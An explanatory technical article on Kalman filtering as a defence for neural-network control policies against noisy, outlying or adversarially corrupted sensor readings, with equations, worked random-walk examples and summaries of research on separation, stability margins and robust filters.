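# Kalman filtering as a defence against corrupted sensor readings in learned control

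## What does a Kalman filter do with a controller's sensor readings?

A Kalman filter is an algorithm that estimates the changing condition of a system, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, from imperfect sensor readings. It alternates between predicting the system's current condition with a mathematical model and correcting that prediction with the newest reading. Rudolf Kálmán published the method in 1960. Stanley Schmidt, at NASA's Ames Research Center, saw that it suited trajectory estimation for the Apollo programme, and it became part of the Apollo navigation computer. Missile submarines, cruise missiles and spacecraft that dock with the International Space Station have also used versions of it for navigation.

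Many newer controllers are learned, meaning that a training algorithm adjusts a neural network until the actions it chooses from the readings score well. Small, well-chosen changes to such a network's input can produce badly wrong actions. A Kalman filter between the sensors and the network is an obvious defence to try, because the network then acts on an estimate based on a model and all the past readings, which reduces the effect of any one bad reading. The size of that reduction depends on what is wrong with the readings and on the filter's assumptions.

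### The control loop

A controlled system's state is the set of quantities that describe it at a given moment, such as a car's position and velocity. Sensors produce a reading of the state that is usually incomplete and always somewhat wrong. An estimator, if there is one, turns the reading into an estimate of the state. The policy, here usually a trained neural network, maps the estimate, or the reading if there is no estimator, to an action such as a steering angle. The action and some random disturbance move the system to its next state, and the loop repeats.

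Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, describe this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. In such a process, a single reading does not reveal the state, so a good policy has to draw on the whole history of readings and actions. That history grows at every step, so practical algorithms compress it. One way is to use a Kalman filter, which reduces the history to a best estimate of the state and a matrix of uncertainties, both of which stay the same size however long the system runs.

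Corrupted sensors give the policy a false reading of the state. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car that plans its route from satellite positioning. If the coordinates are off, the policy picks an action suited to the wrong location, and the car may hit a wall. In their formal model, the policy acts on a perturbed state while the environment still moves on from the true one, so the false reading does damage only through the action. They also construct a three-state example in which an adversary misreports each state. The normally optimal policy then gets zero total reward, while a policy that acts at random still gets some.

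*MDRC* (2026), a defence for traffic-signal controllers, has the same attack surface. It places the attacker between the sensing layer and the controller, with three routes of attack: corrupted sensors, disrupted communication and the failure of part of the sensor network. The filter's position therefore matters, because it can only help with corruption that occurs before the readings reach it. An attacker who can alter the estimate between the filter and the policy bypasses the filter.

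### What can be wrong with a reading

Every sensor has some noise. The usual model for it is Gaussian, meaning that each reading differs from the true value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Large errors are very rare under this model, with an error of more than five standard deviations occurring about once in 1.7 million readings.

Real sensors can make much larger errors than the bell curve predicts. *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes* (Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues, 2024) mentions tracking sensors that record the wrong position of an object, and such a reading can be almost any distance from the truth. A reading far outside the expected noise is called an outlier. *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing* (Särkkä and Svensson, 2023) gives two ways to model outliers. One replaces the bell curve with Student's t-distribution, whose heavy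 tails make extreme values much more frequent. With four degrees of freedom (the number that sets how heavy the tails are), an error beyond five times the distribution's scale occurs about once in 130 readings. The other is a mixture, in which a reading is ordinary with probability 0.9, say, and otherwise falls anywhere in a wide interval.

Chance outliers come at random times and in random directions. An attacker chooses both, and the literature gives attackers different powers.

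Zhang and colleagues let the adversary alter every reading, but only slightly, within a fixed set of states near the true one. *MDRC* tests one such attack, which searches the permitted range for the change that moves the policy's output furthest from its original value. Each altered reading looks plausible on its own. Zhang and colleagues point out that the ordinary partially observable model cannot describe a worst-case adversary, because the model fixes the probability of each observation given the state and the adversary follows no fixed probabilities.

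Other work limits how many sensors are attacked but not how much the attacker can change their readings. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), on flight control, assumes small bounded noise on all *p* sensors and arbitrary changes on at most *s* of them. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) models the attack as an offset *b* added to the true readings of one or more sensors, and uses a Kalman-type filter as the estimator. In a bias attack, the attacker keeps such an offset on one sensor for many time steps, which can look much like a badly calibrated instrument from the readings alone.

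*MDRC* also tests an attacker who simply adds Gaussian noise to the readings, which can be statistically similar to the sensor's own noise. A Kalman filter does the same arithmetic on this noise whether it came from the attacker or the sensor.

### The model and the equations

The standard filter assumes that the system is linear: the next state is a weighted sum of the current state's components plus noise, and so is the reading. In symbols:

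- xₜ = F xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ₋₁ + qₜ
- yₜ = H xₜ + rₜ

Here xₜ is the state at time step t and yₜ is the sensor reading. The matrix F advances the state by one step. B describes the effect of the action uₜ₋₁, and the Buₜ₋₁ term drops out when there is no action. The process noise qₜ represents every influence on the system that the model leaves out, and its covariance matrix is Q. A covariance matrix holds the variance of each component and how much the components vary together. The matrix H maps the state to what the sensors measure, and the measurement noise rₜ has covariance R.

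In Särkkä and Svensson's car example, the state has four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. F adds velocity times elapsed time to the position. The sensor measures only position, so H keeps only the first two numbers.

The filter carries two things from step to step: an estimate mₜ of the state, and a covariance Pₜ that describes how far off the estimate is likely to be. It first predicts:

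- mₜ⁻ = F mₜ₋₁ + B uₜ₋₁
- Pₜ⁻ = F Pₜ₋₁ Fᵀ + Q

The superscript minus marks a value from before the new reading, and ᵀ is the matrix transpose. The estimate moves as the model dictates, and the uncertainty grows by Q, since the system may have drifted. When the reading arrives, the filter updates:

- vₜ = yₜ − H mₜ⁻ (the residual)
- Sₜ = H Pₜ⁻ Hᵀ + R (the residual's expected covariance)
- Kₜ = Pₜ⁻ Hᵀ Sₜ⁻¹ (the gain)
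- mₜ = mₜ⁻ + Kₜ vₜ (the new estimate)
- Pₜ = Pₜ⁻ − Kₜ Sₜ Kₜᵀ (the new covariance)

The residual, also called the innovation, is the reading minus the reading the filter predicted. The filter multiplies the residual by the gain and adds the result to its estimate. When one sensor measures a one-dimensional state directly, the gain is P⁻/(P⁻ + R), a number between 0 and 1. If the prediction is poor or the sensor is precise, the gain is near 1 and the estimate follows the reading. If the prediction is good or the sensor is noisy, the gain is near 0 and the estimate stays near the model.

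When the state has more than one dimension, the gain also corrects quantities that no sensor measures. The sensors measure only the car's position, but errors in position and velocity are correlated in P⁻, so a position reading that differs from the prediction also shifts the velocity estimate. In Särkkä and Svensson's simulation, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate, the root mean square error in the car's position was 0.77 for the raw readings and 0.43 for the filter's estimates.

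Duran-Martin and colleagues write the covariance update in an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

- Pₜ⁻¹ = (Pₜ⁻)⁻¹ + Hᵀ R⁻¹ H

Each reading adds Hᵀ R⁻¹ H to the precision, which is the inverse of the covariance. This amount does not depend on the reading's value, yₜ, and neither do Pₜ⁻, Sₜ or Kₜ. An engineer can therefore compute every covariance and gain before the system is switched on, which reduces the computation needed while it runs. For the same reason, the filter's uncertainty estimate shrinks by exactly as much after an absurd reading as after a sensible one.

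### When the filter is optimal

The filter's guarantees require a linear system with known F, H, Q and R. The two noises must have mean zero and be independent of each other and across time steps. The error in the starting estimate must also have mean zero and a known covariance.

If the noise and the starting error are also Gaussian, the estimate and covariance describe the exact probability distribution of the state given all the readings, and no estimator of any kind has a smaller mean squared error.

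Kálmán's own derivation of the filter used geometric projection and needed only means and covariances. The Gaussian assumption came in as a corollary, and a Bayesian derivation by Ho and Lee in 1964 later gave it a central place. Textbooks often present it as a requirement for using the filter at all, which Uhlmann and Julier (2022) call a misconception in *Gaussianity and the Kalman Filter*, where they collect a page of such statements. Under the weaker assumptions, the guarantee still holds if the designer overstates the covariances to be cautious, whereas the Bayesian version requires the full noise distribution to be exactly right. However, the filter can then no longer give the probability that, for instance, the true position lies within one metre of the estimate.

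The Kalman filter minimises mean squared error among linear estimators, which form a weighted sum of the readings, even when the noise is not Gaussian. Uhlmann and Julier slightly overstate this result by leaving out the restriction to linear estimators. Särkkä and Svensson include it, and so does *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (2026), which calls the Kalman filter the best linear filter in general and the optimal filter when the noise is Gaussian. The restriction matters a lot for heavy-tailed noise, because a nonlinear rule that treats large residuals differently from small ones can do better. Robust filters use such rules. Even the guarantee among linear estimators requires noise with finite variance, which Student's t-distribution with two or fewer degrees of freedom does not have.

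Deliberate corruption can violate the filter's assumptions about sensor noise. A constant offset violates the assumption that the noise averages zero, and a perturbation that the attacker computes from the current state violates the assumption that the noise is independent of the state. A designer can enlarge R, which lowers the gain and makes the estimate respond less to all readings, including uncorrupted ones, but no value of R restores either assumption.

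### Nonlinear systems

Few controlled machines are linear, so engineers have adapted the filter in several ways. The extended Kalman filter replaces each nonlinear function with its tangent at the current estimate and then applies the usual equations. It is simple and popular, but it needs derivatives and works badly where the functions curve sharply. The unscented Kalman filter needs no derivatives. It passes a small set of chosen points through the nonlinear functions and computes a mean and covariance from the results. On a simulated pendulum whose sensor reports only horizontal position, with a noise standard deviation of 0.32, Särkkä and Svensson obtained an error in the angle of 0.17 with the extended filter and 0.10 with the unscented one. The ensemble Kalman filter represents the uncertainty with a collection of sample states and estimates the gain from their spread. Duran-Martin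 and colleagues explain that this avoids storing a very large covariance matrix in problems such as weather forecasting. In all these versions the covariance depends on the readings, because the approximation is made around an estimate that the readings have changed. However, the gain that multiplies each residual still does not depend on the size of that residual.

### A random walk in numbers

The simplest useful example is a random walk: a point on a line that takes a random step at each moment, with one sensor that measures its position. There is no action, and F = H = 1. Let the steps have variance Q = 1 and the sensor noise variance R = 2, so that a typical step is 1 unit and a typical sensor error about 1.4. The filter reduces to

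- predict: mₜ⁻ = mₜ₋₁ and Pₜ⁻ = Pₜ₋₁ + 1
- update: Kₜ = Pₜ⁻/(Pₜ⁻ + 2), mₜ = mₜ⁻ + Kₜ(yₜ − mₜ⁻) and Pₜ = 2Pₜ⁻/(Pₜ⁻ + 2)

After a few steps the variances settle. To find where, write p for the predicted variance. The update turns it into 2p/(p + 2), the next prediction adds 1, and in the steady state the result must equal p again:

- p = 2p/(p + 2) + 1

Multiplying out gives p² − p − 2 = 0, or (p − 2)(p + 1) = 0. A variance cannot be negative, so p = 2. The gain is then 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5, and the variance after the update is 2 × 2/(2 + 2) = 1. The residual has variance 2 + 2 = 4, so in ordinary operation a typical residual is about 2 units.

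The gain approaches its steady value quickly. When the initial estimate is very uncertain, with variance 10, the first four gains are 0.85, 0.57, 0.52 and 0.50. Near the steady state, the remaining difference shrinks about fourfold at each step. Under standard conditions, linear models with constant matrices all show this exponentially fast convergence.

Suppose the filter has settled and its estimate stands at 0. Three ordinary readings might go as follows.

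| Step | True position | Reading | Prediction | Residual | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.0 | +2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1.0 | 1.0 |

At the first step, the filter predicts 0.0 and the sensor reads 2.0. The filter adds half of the residual, 2.0, to its prediction, which gives an estimate of 1.0. It also uses 1.0 as the next prediction, since a random walk is as likely to go left as right. The second reading, 0.0, lowers the estimate by half the difference, to 0.5, and the third raises it to 1.0. The readings were off from the true position by 1.4, 1.2 and 1.2, while the estimates were off by 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7.

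Three steps are too few to establish the long-run error variance, but it is easy to check without assuming Gaussian noise. With a gain of 0.5, the new error is half the old error plus half the random step minus half the sensor noise. The old error, step and noise are independent, with variances of 1, 1 and 2, so the new error has a variance of (1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1. Acting on the raw reading is the same as using a gain of 1, which leaves an error variance of 2. Other fixed gains also give a higher variance than 0.5 does, about 1.57 for a gain of 0.25 and 1.27 for 0.75.

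The filter also makes the estimate slower to follow real changes. If the point suddenly jumps by 4 units and stays there, and the sensor reports this perfectly, the estimate has moved by 2 units after one reading, 3 after two and 3.5 after three. Because each reading moves the estimate only part of the way, a policy that acts on the estimate responds less to noise but also responds late to real changes.

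The settled estimate is half the latest reading, plus a quarter of the one before, plus an eighth of the one before that, and so on. The weights are fixed in advance, so the latest reading gets a weight of one half whether it is 2 or 200. If the prediction is 0, a reading of 200 moves the estimate to 100.

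## Does a learned policy do better when it acts on the filtered estimate?

Filtering has helped learned policies, in simulation and in flight, when sensor readings were missing or had ordinary noise. A separate filter can sit in front of the policy, with a model that the engineer writes down or fits to data beforehand. Alternatively, the filter's equations can form a layer inside the policy network, so that training sets the model along with the network's other weights. The "state" in such a layer need not match any physical quantity.

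A separate filter is easier to check, because an engineer can compare its estimates with the true position on a test track. A built-in filter needs no model in advance, but nobody can compare its estimates with anything outside the network.

### When estimation and control separate

The theoretical case for a separate filter comes from linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. The system is linear, the noise is Gaussian, and the controller minimises a cost that adds up weighted squares of the state and the action. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, review the main result for this problem, the separation principle. The optimal action is a matrix times the Kalman estimate:

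- uₜ = G mₜ

The engineer can work out G as if the state were known, and design the filter without regard to the controller. The squared cost makes this possible. For a one-dimensional state, the expected squared position given the readings is m² + P. In a linear system no action changes P, so the controller can only reduce m², which it does exactly as if the true position were m.

In the random walk example, suppose an actuator can move the point any distance without penalty, and the aim is to keep it at 0. A controller that knows the true position cancels it completely, so only the next random step moves the point away from 0, and the mean squared distance is 1. If the controller cancels the Kalman estimate instead, the estimation error adds 1, for a total of 2. If it cancels the raw reading, the sensor noise adds 2, for a total of 3, so filtering halves the error added by imperfect sensing.

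A policy without a filter can do equally well in this example. After each action the predicted position is 0, so the Kalman estimate is always half of the latest reading. An unfiltered policy that moves the point back by half of each reading takes the same actions, and training on noisy readings could produce such a policy. A filter helps more when one action cannot undo everything that came before, because earlier readings then still carry information about the state.

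### Why the principle does not cover a neural network

In a linear system, the filter's error covariance is the same under any policy, including a nonlinear one such as a neural network, because the filter's prediction includes the action. Georgiou and Lindquist note that early continuous-time proofs often assumed this without the separate argument it needs, and that the difficulty does not arise in discrete time. They also describe a theorem by Wonham that extends separation to nonlinear functions of the estimate and to more general cost functions, under some restrictive technical assumptions.

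Certainty equivalence, the property that the best policy for a known state is also the best policy for an estimated one, usually fails. Suppose the random walk runs beside a drop, and a policy trained on true positions has learned to stop half a unit short of the edge. The settled filter's error has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are Gaussian and the policy stops when the estimate is half a unit short, the point is over the edge 31% of the time. A good policy for estimates would stop further back, but training only on true positions doesn't teach a policy to do this.

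Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, bound the loss from acting on an estimate as if it were the true state. They compare the cost of doing this, using the policy that is optimal for the true state, with the cost of the best possible policy. When the cost and dynamics change smoothly with the state, the difference is at most a constant times the worst expected estimation error. The constant grows with how sharply the cost and dynamics respond to the state, so the bound is of little use where a small change in state has a large effect.

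In one example, a sensor's error is at most r on good readings and at most R on bad ones, which occur with probability at most p. If the policy acts on the latest reading, the error in the bound is (1 − p)r + pR. With r = 1, R = 200 and p = 0.01, this is 2.99, so one bad reading in a hundred nearly triples the bound. The theorem also assumes that the policy is exactly optimal for the true state, which a trained network only approximates.

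Actions can also change how much the controller will know later, which control theorists call the dual effect. For example, a camera-guided aircraft loses sight of its target when it turns away. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts Bar-Shalom and Tse's classical theorem that, for linear systems with quadratic cost, certainty equivalence holds if and only if actions do not affect the estimation uncertainty. Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in one direction of the proof, and a counterexample in which actions affect the error covariance but certainty equivalence still holds.

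The dual effect remains even with a good filter. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) studies linear systems in which the reading depends on the product of the state and the action. The Kalman filter still gives the best estimate, but the best controller is no longer a linear function of that estimate. The classical separation theorem also does not cover linear systems with limits on the state or the action, as *Intrinsic Separation Principles* (2023) notes, and every real actuator has limits.

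### Doyle's result on stability margins

Even where the separation principle holds, the controller is guaranteed to be optimal only if the model is right. A stability margin measures how far the real system can depart from the model before the loop becomes unstable and errors grow instead of dying out. When a linear-quadratic controller acts on the true state, it has a guaranteed gain margin of 6 decibels, a factor of two in the actuator's strength, and a guaranteed phase margin of 60 degrees, which allows for some delay. In *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, Doyle (1978) gave a counterexample showing that no margin is guaranteed when a Kalman filter supplies the state.

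The counterexample has two state variables, one sensor and one actuator. Doyle multiplies the actuator's strength by a factor k, while the filter goes on assuming that k is 1. The loop can only be stable if

- 1 + (1 − k) d f > 0

where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The number q is the weight that the cost puts on the state, and σ is the strength of the process noise in the filter's model. If both are 1, the product d f is about 17.9, and the loop becomes unstable once the actuator is about 5.6% stronger than the filter assumes. If both are 10,000, an excess of 0.01% is enough. A larger q makes the controller more aggressive and a larger σ makes the estimate follow the readings more closely, and engineers had often regarded both as ways to make a design more robust.

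Doyle built this system to show that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margins, though many have comfortable ones. The lesson for designers was to test the margins of each design. Replacing the matrix G with a neural network does not restore a guarantee, so a filter and a policy that each work well alone still need to be tested together, with added delays and with actuators that are stronger or weaker than the model assumes.

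### A filter in front of the policy

In *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning*, Ozan, Nóvoa and colleagues (2025) tried a separate filter on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which has chaotic solutions and describes phenomena such as unstable flame fronts and flowing liquid films. The simulated state was the velocity at 64 points around a ring. The policy controlled eight actuators and had to bring the velocity to zero everywhere with little actuation. The learning algorithm trains two networks, an actor that chooses the action and a critic that estimates the total future reward.

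Without a filter, the agent needed at least 8 sensors when the readings were noise-free. With all 64, it learned to stabilise the system at noise levels up to 5%, but failed at 10% and above. At those levels, the critic's errors grew during training, which left the actor without a useful signal to learn from.

The filtered agent used an ensemble Kalman filter with 50 sample states. An approximate model advanced these states at every step, and the filter corrected them every tenth step using readings with 10% noise. The policy acted on the average of the states. It succeeded with only three sensors, and its returns were comparable to those of the unfiltered agent with 64 noise-free sensors.

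| Agent | Sensors | Noise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Fewer than 8 | None | Fails |
| No filter | 64 | Up to 5% | Stabilises |
| No filter | 64 | 10% and above | Fails |
| Ensemble filter | 3 | 10% | Stabilises |

This is a large gain, but the comparison has gaps. Ozan and colleagues tested the filtered agent only at 10% noise, so we don't know at what level it would fail. The noise was Gaussian, and the filter was given the correct noise level. The unfiltered agent also had no memory of earlier readings, so some of the gain may come simply from combining readings over time.

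The filter also worked with approximate models. One model kept only 16 of the simulated system's 64 wave components. Another was an echo state network, a type of recurrent network that takes little compute to train, fitted to simulations with random actions. Both worked with three sensors. The echo state network's forecasts became inaccurate sooner as the policy calmed the flow, because its training data included no similarly calm flow, but the filter's corrections compensated for this. In the most chaotic setting, the filter needed more sensors and an ensemble of 200 members.

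### A filter inside the network

Luis and colleagues compared a built-in filter with other kinds of network memory, so their results help to separate the effect of filtering from that of memory. Their Kalman filter layer works as follows:

1. A linear layer turns the readings and actions into a list of features at each time step.
2. A second linear layer turns the features into three vectors: an input u, a latent reading w and a noise variance r. The latent reading is what the filter uses in place of the sensor's own reading.
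3. The layer predicts the next latent state as a x + b u. Training sets a, b and the process noise variance, which then stay the same at every time step.
4. It corrects the prediction with the usual Kalman update, using w as the reading and r as its noise variance.
5. A last linear layer passes the estimate on to the policy, without the variance.

Each component of these vectors has its own one-dimensional filter, which uses the same arithmetic as the random walk. The whole network learns from reward alone, with no correct value for the estimate to match, so the layer learns whatever latent state leads to good actions.

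Luis and colleagues describe the gain as an "uncertainty-controlled gate". In neural networks, a gate is a factor between 0 and 1 that scales how much of a signal passes through. If the layer raised the noise variance in the random walk from 2 to 198 for one reading, the gain would drop from 0.5 to 0.01, and a latent reading of 200 would move the estimate from 0 to 2 instead of from 0 to 100. The standard filter cannot adjust the variance for a single reading, because its noise variance is fixed in advance. The layer could learn to assign a high variance to suspicious readings, but only if such readings occur in training and ignoring them earns more reward.

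The network has a direct connection that carries the current reading and action past the memory layers to the actor and critic. A corrupted reading therefore reaches the policy unfiltered, whatever the gain is, which is a second reason not to rely on this design to block bad data.

Luis and colleagues added zero-mean Gaussian noise to the readings in nine tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, which simulates bodies such as a running cheetah and a swinging pendulum. They trained each type of network five times from different random seeds. The filter layer's final performance was the best, or comparable to the best, in five of the nine tasks. It was also the only addition that significantly improved on a plain linear memory. On some tasks, a transformer and two other networks with memory did barely better than a policy with no memory.

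Luis and colleagues also varied the noise level in six of the tasks. The filter layer was most robust on the cheetah, the pendulum and a finger that spins an object. The plain linear memory was more robust on a running walker, and the transformer on a reaching arm and a moving point mass. The researchers found no pattern in the tasks that would explain the difference.

These control tests contained no outliers and no attacker. Luis and colleagues call only one episode adversarial. It was hand-picked from a different experiment, and its misleading readings arose by chance. In that experiment, the agent has to decide whether the average of a noisy signal is above or below zero, and it can take more readings, at a penalty, before it answers. In the picked episode, the average was negative, but the first two readings were large and positive. The agent with the plain linear memory answered wrongly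 after four readings, while the agent with the filter layer took more readings and answered correctly.

Over the whole experiment, the filter layer achieved the highest return of the memory networks by requesting more readings. Bozkurt and colleagues note that a certainty-equivalent policy would never give up reward for a reading, because it treats its estimate as exact. Training the policy together with the filter can avoid this mistake, even though the policy never receives the variance directly.

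### A filter in flight

van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, used a separate filter on a real aircraft. Their drone chases another fixed-wing drone with a single forward-facing camera. A detection program draws a box around the target in each image, and the size of the box gives a rough distance. The Kalman filter turns these detections into estimates of the target's position, velocity and acceleration. The policy receives the position and velocity estimates, their variances and the time since the last detection, and it controls the throttle and control surfaces directly.

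Training on the filter's estimates produced a policy that could intercept, but training on the boxes themselves, with velocities calculated from the difference between successive boxes, did not. This is good evidence that the filter made the task learnable, although van Hamersveld and colleagues do not report a controlled comparison with a network that has a longer memory.

The filter easily compensated for random pixel noise and single missed frames, but long runs of missed frames were harder. When there is no detection, the filter skips its correction and relies on predictions alone, and the variance grows. If the target changes its acceleration by 1 metre per second squared just after the last detection, the prediction is off by 0.2 millimetres one frame later and by about 1 metre after 1.4 seconds. The policy counts as successful if it gets within 3 metres of the target. In simulation,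 the interception rate fell as the average gap between detections grew, then levelled off beyond 1.4 seconds. One real interception succeeded despite a gap of 1.7 seconds.

The filter had no way to recognise a false target. It accepted every detection with a confidence score above 0.3 and then discarded the score, so low-confidence detections had as much influence as high-confidence ones. In the first flight against a real drone, the detector picked up a bird or another aircraft. The estimates looked like an ordinary approach, and the policy flew after the wrong object. It was still following the filter's predictions 3.7 seconds after the last detection. Following predictions had helped it through real dropouts. Training had included noise, dropouts and persistent errors in the box, but no false detections.

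Three of the six flights against the real drone ended in success, with the pilots taking over at close range to avoid a collision.

### What filtering costs

A filter with the wrong kind of model can lag permanently. If the point in the random walk starts to move steadily at 1 unit per step, the settled filter ends up 1 unit behind and stays there, because its model has no velocity. Adding velocity to the state removes this lag. Adding acceleration, as van Hamersveld and colleagues did, lets the filter follow a target that speeds up or turns, but an error in the estimated acceleration makes the predictions worse the longer a dropout lasts.

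Lag matters most in fast manoeuvres. *Revisiting Certainty Equivalence* (Engelsman and Klein, 2026) shows that a nonlinear vehicle's estimated tracking error can differ from the true one in size, phase and delay. Part of the problem is that an ordinary controller treats every change in the estimate as real motion, even when the filter has only corrected itself. Engelsman and Klein subtract the filter's correction, the gain times the residual, when they compute the command. In simulated quadrotor flights at up to 57.6 km/h, this raised the tracking bandwidth, a measure of how fast a movement the vehicle can follow, by 39% and improved stability margins by up to 55%. Their controller is hand-designed, and a learned policy would have to learn a similar correction.

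The filter also makes the policy depend on the filter's assumptions. In the interception work, the distance estimate assumes a wingspan of 1.7 metres. A target with half that wingspan would look twice as far away as it really is. More readings of the same kind would not correct this, because they would all have the same error.

The last drawback arises when an engineer adds a filter to a policy that was trained on clean states. The estimates are closer to the truth than the raw readings, but their errors are correlated over time. In the random walk, half of each estimation error carries over to the next step, while the sensor's errors are independent from step to step. If a policy averages its inputs over a long period, the variance of the error in that average is 1.5 times as large with estimates as with raw readings.

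Training the policy on the output of the filter it will use avoids much of this mismatch. Van Hamersveld and colleagues used the same filter with the same settings in training and in flight. The data rate has to match too. In their early flights, the policy received data 10 to 20 times a second but had been trained at 40 to 50, and they list matching these rates as one of their key insights. Ozan and colleagues found a mismatch within training. When they calculated the reward from the true state but gave the critic the estimate, the critic became unstable whenever the two differed, so they calculated the reward from the estimate too.

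A policy trained this way can still receive estimates unlike any in its training data. In simulated chases from 150 to 200 metres, the filter sometimes estimated that the target was far beyond any distance in that data, and the policy then flew erratically. The same thing probably happened in two of eight real flights against a computer-generated moving target, in which the aircraft steered away and the pilot had to abort.

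## Why can one wild reading ruin a Gaussian filter?

The Kalman gain does not depend on the reading, so doubling the residual doubles the correction, however large the residual already is. There is therefore no upper limit on how far a single reading can shift the estimate.

In the random walk, the settled gain is 0.5. Suppose the estimate and the true position are both 0, the point stays there, and the sensor is perfect except for one reading that is off by 100.

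| Step | Reading | Residual | New estimate | Reported variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | +100 | 50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −50 | 25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −25 | 12.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | −12.5 | 6.25 | 1 |

The estimate jumps by 50, and each good reading then halves the error, so it takes six good readings to bring the error below 1, its typical size in ordinary operation. The reported variance stays at 1 throughout, so a policy that receives both the estimate and the variance, as the interception drone's does, would get no warning.

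The outlier also distorts the residuals that follow. An ordinary residual in this example has a standard deviation of 2, so the residuals of −50, −25, −12.5 and −6.25 all look like faults, although the readings behind them are perfect. The standard filter fails two of the tests that Schick and Mitter (1994) set for a robust filter in *Robust Recursive Estimation in the Presence of Heavy-Tailed Observation Noise*: one outlier among the readings should produce one outlier among the residuals, and the estimation error should stay bounded as a single outlier grows.

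If a controller acts on the estimate, the error actually moves the point. A controller that moves the point back by the full estimate at every step pushes it to −50 after the bad reading, then brings it back to −25, −12.5 and so on. A controller that cancels the raw reading would push the point to −100 and return it to 0 one step later. Filtering halves the worst displacement here, but the point takes longer to return.

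In a nonlinear system, recovery may be slower or not happen at all. After an outlier, the extended Kalman filter linearizes the model around a wrong estimate, so its next corrections can have the wrong size or even the wrong direction.

### What a Gaussian likelihood makes of a huge residual

Bayes' rule multiplies two functions of the state, the prior and the likelihood. The prior describes where the state probably is according to the prediction, and the likelihood is the probability density of the reading for each possible state. In the random walk, the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 2. For a reading of 100, the likelihood is a bell curve centred on 100, also with variance 2. Their product is a bell curve centred on 50 with variance 1.

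This conclusion is strange because 50 is 35 standard deviations from both the prediction and the reading. It follows from the squared penalty in the Gaussian density. Two misses of 35 standard deviations have a smaller total penalty than one miss of 71, so a state far from both sources has a higher probability density than a state that matches one of them exactly.

The slope of the log-likelihood shows how hard a reading pulls on the estimate. With Gaussian noise of variance R, the pull at a distance r from the reading is r/R, like a spring that gets stiffer to hold the further it stretches. A huge residual thus counts as very strong evidence that the state is somewhere else. Under Student's t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom and scale s, the pull is

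- (ν + 1) r / (ν s² + r²)

With ν = 4 and s² = 2, this is 5r/(8 + r²). It rises until r is about 2.8 and then falls, roughly as 5/r. The Laplace distribution is between these two cases. Its density falls off exponentially on both sides of a sharp peak, so its pull has the same strength at every distance.

The next table gives the most probable position in the random walk after one reading, when the prediction is 0. The Laplace noise has variance 2, and the t-distribution is the one just described.

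| Reading | Gaussian | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

All three likelihoods let an ordinary reading of 2 move the estimate by a unit or two. When the reading is 100, the estimate under the t-distribution is almost back at the prediction. Andrade and O'Hagan explain that, in general, a heavy-tailed model may reject an outlier, but a light-tailed one such as the Gaussian cannot. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review formal proofs of such rejection, from a single reading of one quantity up to models with many parameters. They add that the proofs do not yet cover models as complex as those in routine use.

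Rejecting a wild reading is right only if the reading is wrong. If the point really did jump to 100, the t-based estimate of 0.1 is off by almost the whole distance and the Gaussian estimate by half of it. Schick and Mitter exclude such jumps by assuming that outliers occur only in the sensor noise. An outlier in the process noise would change the state abruptly, and at first that change would be indistinguishable from a system failure. Combining a heavy-tailed likelihood for the sensor with a Gaussian model for the movement assumes that wild readings are much more common than wild movements.

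### The influence function

An influence function describes how much one corrupted reading changes an estimator's output, depending on the size of the corruption. For the settled filter in the random walk, a corruption of size c changes the current estimate by 0.5c, the next one by 0.25c and the one after that by 0.125c. Each change is proportional to c, so there is no limit to how far one corrupted reading can move these estimates.

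Yu, Xiu and Palomar (2025), in *Robust Filtering and Learning in State-Space Models*, use the same name for the slope of the log-density of the noise, which measures how strongly a reading pulls on the estimate, not how far the estimate moves. This slope is also unbounded for Gaussian noise, but it is bounded for their asymmetric Laplace distribution, which can allow a stronger pull in one direction than the other.

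A filter's output includes its uncertainty as well as its estimate, and a Bayesian version of the influence function covers both. Duran-Martin and colleagues compare the posterior, the distribution of the state after the update, with and without the corruption:

- PIF(yᶜ) = KL( p(xₜ | yᶜ, earlier readings) ‖ p(xₜ | yₜ, earlier readings) )

Here PIF stands for posterior influence function, yₜ is the true reading and yᶜ is the corrupted one that replaces it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the first density to the second, averaged under the first. It is zero when the distributions are identical. Duran-Martin and colleagues call a filter outlier-robust if its PIF stays below some finite limit for every possible yᶜ.

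For the Kalman filter both posteriors have the same covariance P, so only the shift in the mean contributes:

- PIF(yᶜ) = ½ (yₜ − yᶜ)ᵀ Kᵀ P⁻¹ K (yₜ − yᶜ)

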